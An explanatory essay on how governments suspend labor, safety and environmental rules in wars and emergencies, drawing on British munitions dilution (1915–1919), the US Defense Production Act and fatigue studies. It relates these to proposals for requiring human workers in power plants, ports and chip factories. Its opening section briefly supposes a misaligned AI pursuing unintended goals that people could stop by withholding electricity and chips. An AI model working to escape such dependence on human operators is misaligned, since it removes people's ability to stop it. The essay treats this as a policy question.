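# Suspending Labor, Safety and Environmental Rules in Wars and Emergencies, and What It Implies for Human-Run Infrastructure

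## What these rules are and the legal ways of setting them aside

Laws, licences and union agreements limit who may do a job, how long a shift may last and how much smoke a factory may emit. Governments have often set such rules aside in wars and emergencies. In 1915, British engineering unions agreed to let women and unskilled men do work that custom had reserved for craftsmen. In 2020, American truck drivers carrying relief supplies were allowed to drive for longer than the usual legal limit. Not all of the suspended rules came back afterwards.

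This record bears on a recent proposal from some people who worry about AI. They want power plants, ports and chip factories to keep needing people on site, even after machines could run them. They fear a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Such an AI would need electricity and chips, so if the supply of both stops when workers walk out, it depends on people, and people keep a way to stop it. But the proposal relies on a rule, and countries have long suspended rules about work during wars and shortages, so it is unclear whether this one would survive a war.

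A *human chokepoint* is a point in critical infrastructure that cannot run for long unless people are physically there and willing to work. An engineer who monitors a plant from another city does not make it a chokepoint, because whoever controls the network can cut the engineer out. A watchman does not make it one either if his absence would change nothing. Ports are an example of a chokepoint. On most container ships, dockworkers still fasten and release the containers by hand, and a port backs up quickly when they strike. They do this work because machines cannot yet do it cheaply, not because a law requires it. A *human-operation mandate* is a rule that would keep human chokepoints in place even where machines could do the work. It would cost operators little until the machines were good enough, and more with every year after that. People disagree about when that point will come.

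### What the rules fix

A *mandate* is a rule that an employer or operator must follow. Mandates differ in what they require, and these differences affect how a government suspends them and who gets hurt when it does.

| What the mandate fixes | Example | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do a job | A union rule reserving a lathe for men who have served an apprenticeship | The craftsman's place in the trade |
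| How long a person may work | The US limit of 11 hours' driving for truckers between long rests | The driver and everyone else on the road |
| How many people must be present | The minimum number of licensed operators on shift at a US nuclear plant | The public |
| What exposure a worker may face | The US limit of 50 millisieverts of radiation a year for nuclear workers | The worker's health |
| What a plant may emit | The sulfur dioxide limit in a coal plant's permit | People who live downwind |

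Some of these rules protect workers from harm, and others protect their jobs, wages and bargaining power. The radiation limit protects them from harm, because a higher dose raises the risk of cancer. The apprenticeship rule mostly protects the craftsman's wage and bargaining power, although a newcomer at the lathe may also spoil some metal. Minimum crew rules may do both, which makes them harder to classify. A union defending the second person in a locomotive cab will point to accidents, and the railway will reply that the union is defending jobs.

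A human-operation mandate would fall partly on each side of this division. On paper it would look like a job-protecting rule, since it would require people where a machine might do as well or better, and a power company could fairly complain of paying workers it didn't need. But its purpose would be to prevent a kind of harm to everybody that no accident statistics yet record. Most wartime suspensions, such as lifting an hours limit, get more labor out of the people on site, whereas suspending this mandate would let the operator send them home.

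### Seven ways to set a rule aside

A *suspension* is any official act that temporarily stops a rule from binding. Suspensions differ in who issues them, what remains of the rule afterwards, and who can still go to court.

Britain used two of these methods in 1915 on the same set of workshop customs. In March, union leaders signed a negotiated agreement at the Treasury to relax, for the length of the war, practices that held back munitions output. Such an agreement works only as far as union members go along with it. In July, Parliament passed the Munitions of War Act, which made it an offence to insist on such practices in the factories it covered. In return, the unions got a *restoration pledge*, a promise to restore the suspended rule or practice when the emergency ended.

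A *waiver* or *exemption* is narrower than a statute. The regulator excuses named parties, or a class of them, from a rule that still binds everyone else. It often requires a substitute safeguard in exchange, called a *compensating condition*. In 2020, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission let short-staffed plants exceed its work-hour limits if they kept to looser ones.

Under *enforcement discretion*, the regulator leaves the rule in force but decides not to punish breaches. In March 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed routine monitoring caused by the pandemic. Unlike a waiver, this does not make the breach legal, though the two may feel the same to a plant manager. Several American environmental statutes let private citizens sue a polluter directly, and an agency's decision not to seek penalties does not bind them.

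An *override order* is a government order to act that takes precedence over conflicting rules. The recipient has to obey it, whereas using a waiver is optional. For example, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run in an emergency even if doing so breaks an environmental limit.

All of these require someone in authority to make a decision during the emergency. A *deviation clause*, by contrast, is written into the rule or licence beforehand and leaves the decision to the person in charge on the spot. American nuclear licences contain one that lets operators depart from a licence condition in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it and they can see no adequate action that the licence allows. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure.

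The last method is to keep the rule and change the number in it. In March 2011, during the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government raised the emergency dose limit for workers at the plant from 100 to 250 millisieverts. A *raised limit* is easy to overlook in the records because an employer who exposes a worker to 200 millisieverts under the new limit hasn't broken the law.

Anyone drafting a human-operation mandate could close some of these routes by leaving out the deviation clause, giving the regulator no power to grant waivers, and stating that emergency orders under other laws do not override it. Enforcement discretion is harder to rule out, because agencies have wide freedom over which breaches to pursue. No drafter can stop a later legislature from passing a statute setting the mandate aside. Careful wording can at most make the decision public and slow it down, which may still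 help a good deal if the crisis is short.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which comes up early in American discussions of emergency production, lacks some of the powers people often attribute to it. Congress passed it in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and modeled it on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The original Act had seven titles, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a guide for Congress. Four lapsed in 1953, ending the president's powers under the Act to requisition property, fix wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes, and control credit. Of the three that remain, Title I contains the powers of compulsion, Title III offers companies loans and purchases to expand their capacity, and Title VII holds definitions and general provisions.

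Section 101, in Title I, lets the president require a company to accept a contract and to perform it ahead of its other business. The government does this by putting a rating on the order, either DO or the higher DX. Suppose a factory that makes transformers has an ordinary order from a utility, a DO order from the Army and a DX order for a missile program. If all three need the same capacity, the DX order goes first, the DO order second and the utility's order last. The government can also give priority to the factory's purchases from its suppliers, so that the steel arrives in time. Regulations list some grounds for refusing a rated order, but the department in charge can direct the company to take it anyway. Few programs get a DX rating, but DO ratings are routine. The Defense Department writes a priority rating into virtually every eligible contract.

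The other power in Title I is *allocation*, which lets the government control how materials, services and facilities are shared out in general, rather than reorder one company's queue. American planners did this in the Second World War when they rationed critical metals among factories. To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship to civilian buyers. Neenan and Nicastro report no presidential allocation since the Cold War, but they rely on a government report covering 2017, so they do not establish whether the power was used in the pandemic. Allocation is the basis for the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a standing arrangement in which airlines commit aircraft for military use in a crisis and get preference for government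 traffic in return.

In 1950, "national defense" was a fairly tight limit on these powers, because the phrase meant the work of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and agencies substantially concerned with defense. Congress has since widened it to include energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The government used priority ratings in 2001 to get natural gas to utilities facing blackouts, and in 2017 for disaster relief in Puerto Rico. Federal auditors counted at least 73 uses of Title I against COVID-19 between March 2020 and September 2021. The present definition easily covers power plants and ports, where a human-operation mandate would apply.

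The Act does not repeal safety or labor law. Section 101 gives a rated contract priority over "any other contract or order", and a statute is neither. A chip factory with a DX order must still pay overtime, guard its machines and keep within its emission permit. The government also cannot use the priority power to make anybody work, because the section expressly excludes employment contracts. It cannot control wages under Title I unless Congress passes a joint resolution allowing it. So a rated order for chips would not by itself entitle the owner to run the factory without the staff required by a human-operation mandate. The owner would also need a waiver or one of the other instruments, though the rated order would give him a strong case for requesting one.

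Section 707 comes closer than any other part of the Act to setting other rules aside. It provides that "no person shall be held liable for damages or penalties" for anything that results, directly or indirectly, from complying with a rule or order under the Act (text from govinfo, the federal government's publishing site). The protection lasts even if a court later strikes the order down. The Energy Department repeats it in its regulations on priority orders (published in the eCFR, the online code of federal rules). The protection applies most clearly in contract disputes. If the utility sues the transformer factory for the delay, for example, the factory can cite the Army's order in its defense.

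It is much less clear whether the shield would cover a factory that broke a safety rule to meet a rated order's deadline. A company's lawyers would point to the broad words "penalties" and "indirectly". But an order to deliver by June does not normally require skipping a safety check, so it is hard to argue that skipping one was compliance with the order. Neenan and Nicastro describe the immunity as limited and add that it gives a contractor no blanket protection against claims by injured third parties. The government does not automatically reimburse contractors for such claims either. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make it reimburse two manufacturers of Agent Orange, the herbicide used in Vietnam, for the costs of veterans' lawsuits. An employer in this position therefore has an argument it can make in court, but that protects it less than a waiver would.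 The question became practical in April 2020, when President Trump invoked the Act to keep meatpacking plants open.

Most of the Act, including Title I, expires unless Congress renews it. These provisions lapsed from September 30, 2025, until November, when Congress extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense law passed in December 2025 extended them to September 30, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed a stopgap spending law on September 2, 2026. That law extended the provisions to December 11, 2026, according to the Congressional Record text on govinfo.

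Section 707 has no expiry date, so a company that had obeyed a rated order kept its protection through the autumn of 2025, while the Act's own power to issue new orders had lapsed. Other laws, such as the Selective Service Act of 1948, contain narrower priority powers. Lapses have had little effect in any case. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, finds at least one other in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Congress later backdated the renewal to the day the Act had expired.

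A bill now before Congress would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, and narrow the priority power. The president can currently use that power whenever he deems an order necessary or appropriate for national defense. The bill would limit it to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The new condition would restrain everyday use of the priority ratings more than crisis use, since the president declares national emergencies himself.

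## Rules on who may do a job: British munitions work, 1915 to 1919

In 1914, custom more than law determined who did which jobs in a British engineering works. "Engineering" then meant the machinist's trade of turning, boring and fitting metal. Boys learned it in an apprenticeship of several years, after which they could make a part from a drawing and a rough piece of steel. A machinist's union was usually the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, which had 174,253 members and did not admit women. Its rules kept women, unskilled men and non-members off certain kinds of work, according to *Economic Effects of the World War upon Women and Children* (Andrews and Hobbs, 1921), an American study of wartime Britain. Other rules limited overtime and the number of machines one worker could tend.

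These rules came out of a long quarrel over pay. Suppose a turner earned a shilling for each part and found a way to make twelve a day instead of eight. His employer would often cut the price per part until he earned about what he had before. J. R. Clynes, a union leader and Labour MP, told the House of Commons in 1919 that the more efficient a workman made himself, the less he got for it, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He added that solicitors and barristers guarded their own lines of work just as strictly.

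In the winter of 1914 the army needed more shells than anyone had planned for, and the men who could make them were enlisting. Chris Wrigley reports in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that munitions factories were about 14,000 workers short by June 1915, and that a fifth of engineers had joined the forces by July. Shells are made in long runs of identical pieces, so a newcomer could learn part of the work quickly if the union let her use the lathe. In December 1914 the engineering employers asked the unions to suspend their rules for the rest of the war, without success.

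### From the Treasury Agreement to the Munitions of War Act

In February 1915 a government committee proposed that workers making shells and fuses stop holding back output, that employers not cut piece rates in response, and that more women come into the work. David Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer, put a wider version of this exchange to union leaders at the Treasury on March 17. He asked them to give up all restrictions on output and to take disputes to arbitration. In return, the government would take control of the firms concerned and limit their profits. The miners' delegates withdrew on the first day, according to *Wartime revolution in trade union conditions*, a history by the TUC, the national federation of unions. On March 19 the remaining delegates, except those from the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, accepted the terms. No women's labor organization was represented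 at the conference.

The *Treasury Agreement* committed the leaders only to recommend the changes to their unions. Employers had to promise that any departure from pre-war practice would last only for the war, and they had to keep a record of each change, open to government inspection. After the war they had to give preference in hiring to men who had enlisted or who already worked for them. Employers who let in semi-skilled men or women could not lower the customary rate for the job as a result, which dealt with the craftsman's most immediate fear, that an employer would use the newcomer to undercut him.

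An agreement on engineering work meant little without the main engineering union, so ministers went back to the engineers, who signed on March 25 with conditions. The union would relax its rules only on war work. The government would limit profits in the shops concerned and use its influence to bring the old conditions back. Under a further clause, machines introduced during the war would go afterward to whichever class of workmen had done the most similar work before the war. Without that clause, an employer who bought an automatic lathe in 1916 and put women on it from the first day could later argue that there was no pre-war custom on that lathe to restore.

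The agreement lasted little more than three months. A contemporary explanation, quoted by Andrews and Hobbs, was that many craftsmen thought they were surrendering what they had inherited while their employers made no comparable sacrifice. *Explanations for Law Reform* (Rubin, 1987) recounts how Lloyd George, who became minister of munitions in June, lost patience with the unions' lukewarm compliance and turned to compulsion. He first explained his plans to selected union leaders, several of whom accepted the new law as a wartime sacrifice. The socialist writer G. D. H. Cole thought the law was just as dangerous despite their consent.

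The Munitions of War Act of July 2, 1915, let the minister declare any munitions works a "controlled establishment". There it suspended every "rule, practice, or custom not having the force of law" that tended to restrict production or employment. Anyone who urged a workmate to keep to such a rule committed an offence. *Employers and Workmen* (Fyfe 1917), a handbook by a Glasgow judge who chaired the tribunals that enforced the Act, reproduces the text. The clause did not suspend the factory statutes, which had the force of law. It did apply to some employers' rules, and Fyfe reports a case in which an agreement that workmen should not join a union counted as a restrictive custom.

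Judges interpreted "munitions work" broadly, to include even the repair of a colliery's railway wagons. By February 1917 the ministry controlled 4,285 establishments, in addition to 103 government munitions factories. A workman who broke the rules risked a fine of £3. The owner could keep profits only up to a fifth above his pre-war average, and faced a fine of up to £50 if he broke his obligations.

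The Act's second schedule set out the owner's obligations, repeating the Treasury terms almost word for word, including the duty to record each departure. Most of the Act was due to lapse with the Ministry of Munitions, but Parliament kept the employer's undertakings enforceable for twelve months after the war. The Act left out the extra terms the engineers had won on March 25. Andrews and Hobbs thought that losing the clause on new machines, in particular, had seriously weakened the unions' position.

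### How dilution worked

This was called *dilution*, meaning that less skilled workers took over parts of skilled men's work. Shell making is an example. Workers had to cut a rough steel forging to length, turn the outside down to size, bore the inside, shape the nose, cut a thread for the fuse and groove the body for the copper band that grips the gun's rifling. An apprenticed turner could do much of this on one lathe, choosing and grinding his own tools and measuring as he went.

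Under dilution, the manager gave each cut to a separate lathe. A skilled man set the tool and fixed the stops so the machine cut to the same depth every time. The newcomer clamped in a shell, ran the cut, checked it with a gauge and passed the shell to the next machine. She could learn that one operation in weeks, and one skilled man could keep a row of lathes going. The factory needed fewer skilled men, but it could not run long without them.

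In August 1915 the trade paper *The Engineer* described a new department that made projectiles for guns of up to 4.5 inches, where a few expert men supervised and taught a workforce of women. Much of the women's work was more than repetition, according to the paper, and taxed their intelligence "to a high degree". As women gained experience, some took on the whole of a skilled man's job. Thom notes in *Women and Work in Wartime Britain* that historians still disagree about how far women did men's work, partly because it is hard to decide whether a woman who repeated one cut all day was doing the turner's job.

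The ministry divided the country into 43 districts in August 1915 and named three commissioners in each to promote dilution. Its dilution officers then went from works to works, asking what labor the employer needed and planning with him how to use more women and unskilled men. Under instructions of that November, the employer was first to ask his workmen to form a deputation, explain the change to it and seek its consent. If that failed, he could try the local union officials. He was to go ahead only after both had refused, leaving the dispute to compulsory arbitration. He also needed the ministry's approval to put women on the most highly skilled work.

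The government had the legal power to impose dilution but nearly always negotiated. *The Times* complained in the spring of 1917 that officials were debating suspended rules "from town to town, from lodge to lodge, and from works to works". Officials replied that men had disobeyed awards made without their consent. Employers also needed persuading. The ministry sent out photographs, a monthly *Dilution Bulletin* and expert women to show doubtful managers that women could do a particular job. A senior factory inspector observed in 1917 that employers would not try women while they could still get men, though those who did try them were pleased.

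The numbers rose a great deal all the same. Andrews and Hobbs give official figures for women's employment at the two ends of the period:

| Trade | Women, July 1914 | Women, July 1918 | Women's share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 170,000 | 594,000 | 9% to 25% |
| Chemical | 40,000 | 104,000 | 20% to 39% |
| Wood | 44,000 | 79,000 | 15% to 32% |
| Government establishments | 2,000 | 225,000 | 3% to 47% |
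| All industry | 2,178,600 | 2,970,000 | 26% to 37% |

The metal trades alone gained 424,000 women. At Woolwich Arsenal, the government's main ordnance works, the number of women rose from 125 in 1914 to 25,000 in 1917. But in October 1916, more than a year after the Act, the ministry complained that the "average of dilution remains very low". It then used its position as the customer to set terms on who could be employed. From March 31, 1917, every contract for shells between 2.75 and 4.5 inches required that women, whom custom had kept off this work two years earlier, make up 80 percent of the employees. On larger shells, the contractor had to follow the ministry's instructions on the proportions of women and of semi-skilled and unskilled men.

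British officials visiting America in November 1917 said that women did 80 percent of all munitions work. That is hard to reconcile with women's 47 percent share in government establishments the following summer. In June 1917 Christopher Addison, the minister, had told the Commons only that women did 60 to 80 percent of the machine work on shells, fuses and trench warfare supplies. His claim is easier to believe, because this work was repetitive and best suited to dilution.

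### The Clyde and the strikes of 1917

Early on, opposition was strongest in the shipyards and engineering works along the Clyde, around Glasgow. In October 1915 the authorities jailed three shipwrights from the Fairfield yard over the Act's ban on strikes. Rubin describes how threats of a general strike then pushed the government to rethink the law. Parliament amended the Act in January 1916. The dilution strikes on Clydeside brought together craftsmen who wanted to keep their trade closed and socialists who objected to private firms profiting from restrictions on labor.

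Historians have argued over how much dilution mattered. Communist accounts and James Hinton's history of the shop stewards' movement describe the Clyde as a center of militant struggle from below. Alastair Reid, drawing on his research on shipbuilding, replied that dilution was contentious only on the Clyde and that historians had exaggerated its importance. Wrigley, who reviews the dispute in 1914-1918-online, agrees that there was no revolutionary crisis but also points to militant stewards in Sheffield and Coventry.

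The strikes of May 1917 support Wrigley's account of the geography, since they hit the main engineering centers other than the Clyde. *The Lloyd George Coalition Governments* (Wrigley 2023) reports that they involved 200,000 men and the loss of 1.5 million working days. One grievance was the extension of dilution to private commercial work. In March 1915 the engineers had insisted that they would relax their rules only for war work, so they had reason to think the government was breaking its word. They also resented the leaving certificates that munitions workers needed to change jobs, and a plan to end the scheme that kept skilled engineers out of the army.

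Conscription made dilution more threatening. Dilution officially meant employing more women "with a view to releasing men", and many of the men released would go to the front. A craftsman who taught a woman his job might be sent to fight once she could replace him. The government arrested seven strike leaders, then agreed to drop the charges when they promised to keep to a settlement that Addison had reached with their union. Wrigley counts these strikes among those in which ministers conceded much.

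Outside munitions, employers could not rely on the Act, so officials called conferences and helped them reach agreements with the unions in one trade after another, from cotton to cutlery. Under the leather trade's agreement of June 1915, which was typical, employers could put women on men's work only when they could not get men, and they had to pay the women men's rates and consult the local union in each case. In electroplating and leather gloves, individual men went on obstructing the change after their unions had signed.

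### The pledge comes due

The *restoration pledge* fell due with the Armistice in November 1918. Lloyd George, by then prime minister, repeated it that month to a meeting of unions and employers, and a committee of both sides began advising the government on how to carry it out. The bill still took until the following summer, and Clynes complained that the delay had caused suspicion. Robert Horne, the minister of labour, told the Commons that he had found records of between 30,000 and 40,000 departures from pre-war customs but thought the list was far from complete. He attributed three quarters of them mainly to women working on machines that only men had worked before.

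The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act received royal assent on August 15, 1919. It gave employers two months to restore the customs they had set aside and required them to keep those customs for a year. An employer who did not comply faced a fine of £25 a day, though a complainant had to give him a week's notice first. Factories built during the war had to adopt the customs of similar works nearby, which partly filled the gap left in 1915.

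Ronald McNeill, an MP, asked why Parliament should restore by law rules that had never rested on law. Horne replied that the government had given a pledge and had no other way to make employers honor it. Clynes said more bluntly that the unions did not trust employers to do so voluntarily. For a year, employers faced a daily fine for not following customs they had always been free to contest, and the unions had a stronger legal claim to those customs than before the suspension.

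Rubin (1989), in *Law as a Bargaining Weapon*, interprets that claim as something the unions could trade. A union that could take a firm before a tribunal might offer to leave a custom suspended in return for something it wanted more, such as the skilled rate for whoever worked the machine. In 1917 the *Glasgow Herald* had already reported one speaker's view that the best use of the pre-war conditions was to "barter them for better conditions". Horne, too, called the bill a preliminary to negotiations between employers and unions.

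Few disputes reached the tribunals. Rubin cites a history of Clyde industry that puts the number of complaints at 25. In a Yorkshire case, the engineers' district delegate had to appeal before the tribunal fined the firm £50, the maximum for two days of default. When a Scottish appeal judge ruled for an employer's reading of the Act, the head of the labor ministry privately conceded that the decision was "not in harmony with the promises" made to the unions.

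### What happened to the women, and what came back

Most of the women had left munitions work before the Act passed. Reported unemployment among women peaked at 494,000 in the first week of March 1919, five months before royal assent, because the government had stopped ordering shells. The figure fell to 29,000 by November, but that does not show that women had found comparable work. Unemployment payments to civilians ended the same month, and critics had already protested that officials were withholding payments to push women into laundries and domestic service at very low wages.

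The Act then worked against many of the workers who remained. It applied to individual establishments, not to whole trades. If women had replaced men in an establishment because of the war, and this had changed the custom of the trade, men were to replace the women, as the minister of labour confirmed in Hansard (1920). Employers could still contest the facts, as when the woodcutting machinists' union accused a Glasgow firm of packing-box makers of keeping women on against pre-war practice. That case ended in the firm's favor in February 1921. Clynes had supported the bill, but he warned that hundreds of thousands of workers outside the unions had played no part in the bargain, including women whom the war had left to support a household.

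The TUC history presents the Act as fulfilling the wartime agreement, and there is a good case for that view. Parliament legislated within a year of the Armistice, employers and unions agreed the text, and the Act carried real penalties. Cole, a critic of the wartime law, thought that the unions' campaigning had led employers to take the "line of least resistance" and let the customs return. The small number of complaints fits this account, but it could also mean that unions traded their claims away or doubted they could win.

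Other evidence suggests that prewar practices did not fully return. Horne assured the Commons that the bill would not bring back customs that had impeded output, yet those were the customs the unions had given up. Andrews and Hobbs, writing soon after the war, expected a compromise in engineering that would let women stay in at least the semi-skilled work. The legal duty lasted only a year. Rubin traces the background of the 1922 engineering lockout, which the union lost, partly to the disputes over restoration.

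On balance, the government kept its promise as worded. It had promised only to restore the customs, not to protect them afterwards, and a year's protection gave the craftsmen a chance to bargain before employers could challenge the customs again. It is harder to say how much of the old practice returned because of the Act. After the shell contracts ended, many works went back to varied orders that needed all-round skill, and employers would have wanted craftsmen for those even without the Act.

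Unlike a limit on hours, the craft rules protected workers from being replaced, and restoring the rules could not undo all the effects of suspending them. Even with dilution, the number of male engineering workers, excluding ordnance, rose by 23 percent during the war, but the craftsmen feared what would happen afterward. An employer who had watched a newcomer learn part of the trade in a few weeks would still know it could be done after the rules came back.

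## Limits on working hours and what fatigue research found

Before the war, Britain's Factory Acts normally limited women and young people to 60 hours of work a week. Unions and employers set men's hours by agreement, but the legal limit affected men too because they often relied on the work of women and boys. Britain had also joined an international convention that barred women from night work.

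When war broke out in 1914, the government suspended the regulations on working hours in plants making war material and lifted the ban on night work. Men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week and sometimes more than 100, according to an official report quoted in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014). Sunday work returned. Some factories moved a crew from the day shift to the night shift by keeping it at work for 18 hours.

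Employers still needed permission to work women and the young beyond the usual limits. A general order for munitions factories allowed these workers up to 67½ hours a week. By November 1915 the Home Office had issued about 50 orders allowing Sunday work by women, girls and boys, and another 30 for boys alone. Most had compensating conditions, such as time off on Saturday or no work on two Sundays in a row. These details appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917), which reprinted the British reports for American readers.

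### The Health of Munition Workers Committee

In September 1915 the Ministry of Munitions appointed a committee to advise on fatigue, hours and health. Sir George Newman, a doctor, chaired it. Its members included physiologists, factory inspectors, an employer and J. R. Clynes, the Labour MP who later spoke for the restoration bill. Christopher Addison reminded one member that the committee's purpose was "securing an improved output of munitions of war", according to *Industrial Fatigue and the Productive Body* (Blayney, 2019).

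The committee defined fatigue as a reduced capacity for work and measured it by output, not by how tired workers felt. Blayney calls this circular, because the committee used fatigue to explain falling output and falling output to measure fatigue. The circularity matters little if the question is whether long hours produced more shells. But under this definition, a woman who kept up her output while exhausted did not count as fatigued.

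The committee's first memorandum, in November 1915, dealt with Sunday work. Most employers it consulted disliked Sunday work because it meant high wages and overworked foremen, and many said that seven days' labor produced only six days' output. They continued because the army wanted shells and some workers wanted the double pay. The committee thought competition made it hard for one firm to stop alone, so it suggested restricting Sunday work at all controlled establishments.

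One firm cut its men's scheduled week from 78½ hours to 65½. Over the next three months, they worked an average of 60 hours a week, slightly more than the 59½ they had averaged before. The longer schedule had mainly led to more absences. Few employers had such figures. The Hospital's *Industrial Efficiency and Fatigue* (1917) reports that hardly any of the committee's witnesses had exact data to support their views on fatigue.

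In January 1916 the committee recommended limiting men to an average of 65 to 67 hours a week, including overtime, and women to 60. Boys could work up to the men's limit, though employers were to try to keep those under 16 to 60 hours. The committee preferred shifts to overtime, since a fresh crew could keep the machines running all day. It thought eight-hour shifts impractical for most men because there were too few workers, supervisors and places to live.

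### How Vernon measured output

Horace Vernon, an Oxford physiologist, had spent a university vacation working in a Birmingham munitions factory before he joined the committee's investigators. He studied groups of workers who did the same task on the same machines for months. They earned piece rates, so the factory already counted what they made. The wartime ban on restricting output also helped him, because workers no longer held back to protect the price per part.

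Vernon's largest group was 100 women who turned aluminum fuse bodies. Each woman stood at a lathe and put every piece through seven boring and cutting operations. Vernon left out women who were still learning. He divided the group's output by the hours actually worked, and set the hourly output before Christmas 1915 at 100.

In those weeks the women worked 68.2 hours on average, for a weekly output of 68.2 × 100, or 6,820. By the following spring they were working 59.7 hours and their hourly output had risen to 123, so their weekly output was about 7,343. They were producing 8 percent more while working 8.5 fewer hours. Growing skill did not explain the rise, because experienced and newer women had improved equally, and the factory had not changed the tools or the metal.

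Vernon also had a comparison that was close to an experiment. In the summer of 1915, 17 of the women worked shorter weeks while 14 others kept to the usual long ones. By the last three weeks, the short-hours group was making 18 percent more per hour than the other group. When both groups were again working the same long hours, their output was identical.

The 8 percent gain depends on which weeks are counted. When calculating average hours, Vernon excluded weeks in which a woman worked less than 45 hours, which he attributed to sickness. Such weeks rose from 4 percent of the total before Christmas to 12 percent in early spring, and whole weeks of absence rose too. Including these weeks removes roughly all of the gain. The women on the factory's books were still making about as much as before in less time, which was a good result for the ministry.

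Shorter hours did not help in every job:

| Group | Average weekly hours | Change in weekly output |
|---|---|---|
| Men cutting fuse threads by hand (very heavy) | 61.5 to 55.4 | up 10% |
| Youths doing similar hand work | 68.3 to 57.0 | up 19% |
| Women turning fuse bodies (moderately heavy) | 68.2 to 59.7 | up 8% |
| Women tending thread-milling machines (light) | 67.4 to 59.3 | down 4% |
| Youths tending boring machines (light) | 75.6 to 59.4 | down 15% |

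The youths in the last row changed a fuse cap about four times a minute and otherwise stood and waited. The machine set the pace, so rest could not speed them up much, and shorter hours reduced output. In August 1916 Vernon proposed limits ranging from 56 hours a week or less for the heaviest jobs to about 70 for youths on light machines. He considered these the most that a country at war could get out of its workers, and thought peacetime hours should be considerably shorter. His records covered only people strong enough to stay in the job.

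Hourly output also took time to respond to shorter hours. It barely changed for about a month after the fuse turners' hours first fell in late January. A manager who tried shorter hours for two weeks would have seen total production drop and might well have gone back to the old schedule.

### Night work, sickness and injury

In early 1916 the committee thought night work uneconomical because output tended to fall in the last hours of a 12-hour night shift and workers slept badly by day. It changed its view of one common arrangement after later figures showed that women who alternated between weeks of day and night work produced as much at night as by day. Women who worked nights permanently did much worse, which the committee put down to lost sleep. It accepted that night work would continue until the war ended.

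Thomas Loveday, a philosopher by training, collected sickness records from factories around the country. He wrote that the effect on health of long hours, and especially of Sunday work, was "undoubtedly most deleterious". He also objected to the custom of starting work before breakfast, which he found unhealthy and unproductive.

The committee treated accidents and spoiled work as secondary signs of fatigue. It blamed the abnormal demands of munitions work for a rise in accidents, and urged factories to guard their machines and record every injury. Pencavel cites an American study of over 10,000 workers between 1987 and 2000. After adjusting for several other differences between workers, injury rates were 37 percent higher among those who worked at least 12 hours a day and 23 percent higher among those who worked at least 60 hours a week.

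Recent factory surveys have found more injuries among people who work longer hours. *Prevalence of occupational injuries among workers in the iron and steel industries*, a 2025 survey of 321 workers in Tanzania, found that 70 percent of those working more than 10 hours a day had been hurt in the past year, compared with 49 percent of the rest. Fatigue may not explain the whole gap, because people who work longer hours also spend more time near furnaces and other hazards. *Occupational injuries and their sociodemographic, workplace, and behavioral determinants* (2024) found that, after adjusting for other factors, the odds of injury among Ethiopian factory workers were about three times as high for those working more than 48 hours a week, with a wide plausible range of 1.6 to 8.4 times. Surveys taken at a single point in time also cannot rule out the possibility that the most dangerous jobs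 have the longest hours.

### Pencavel's reanalysis

John Pencavel, an economist at Stanford, reanalyzed Vernon's figures using modern statistics. He had 122 weekly observations on four groups: the fuse turners, 40 women milling threads, 56 men threading fuse bodies by hand and 15 youths on boring machines. Their average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. He allowed the level of output to differ between groups but assumed that extra hours affected all four in the same way.

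Pencavel's model fits a straight line to weeks below 49 hours and a curve to longer weeks, with the two joining smoothly. He chose 49 partly because it fitted best and partly because many countries adopted a 48-hour week soon after the war. He estimated the *elasticity* of output, the percentage change in output that goes with a 1 percent change in hours, at 1.00 below 49 hours and 0.17 from 49 hours up. A 10 percent increase in hours therefore went with 10 percent more output in the shorter weeks but only 1.7 percent more in the longer ones.

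Suppose a worker makes 100 parts an hour in a normal week. Pencavel's curve then gives her weekly output, for a week of *H* hours at or above 49, as roughly

100 × *H* − 3.6 × (*H* − 49)²

| Hours a week | Parts a week | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4,800 | 100 |
| 56 | about 5,420 | 97 |
| 70 | about 5,410 | 77 |

Lengthening a woman's working week from 48 hours to 56 adds about 620 parts to her output, but she produces no more in 70 hours than in 56. Output peaks at about 63 hours, close to the 60-hour limit that the Factory Acts had set for women.

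People often confuse three claims about long hours: that output per hour falls, that the extra hours add little, and that total output falls. Vernon's data are good evidence that output per hour falls once people work more than about 50 hours a week. They also support the claim that extra hours add little, but mainly for very long weeks. In the example, each hour between 49 and 56 still adds about 75 parts, which is worth having when shells are short, while each hour between 56 and 63 adds only about 24.

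The evidence that total output falls is weaker. Groups averaged more than 61 hours in only about a quarter of the longer weeks, so few observations lie beyond the peak. Pencavel prefers the cautious conclusion that extra hours beyond 60 hardly change output.

Many of the longest weeks also included Sunday work. When Pencavel accounted for Sunday work separately, weekly output peaked at 68 hours instead of 63, and working on Sunday cut the week's output by about 10 percent for the same number of hours. Much of the apparent harm from very long weeks therefore came from losing the day of rest. The coefficients in his table imply that a 70-hour week with Sunday work produced about a tenth more than a 48-hour week without it, although he writes that the 48-hour week produced slightly more. They also imply that a six-day week of 56 hours produced about 4 percent more than a seven-day week of 70,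 which is close to what the committee had argued.

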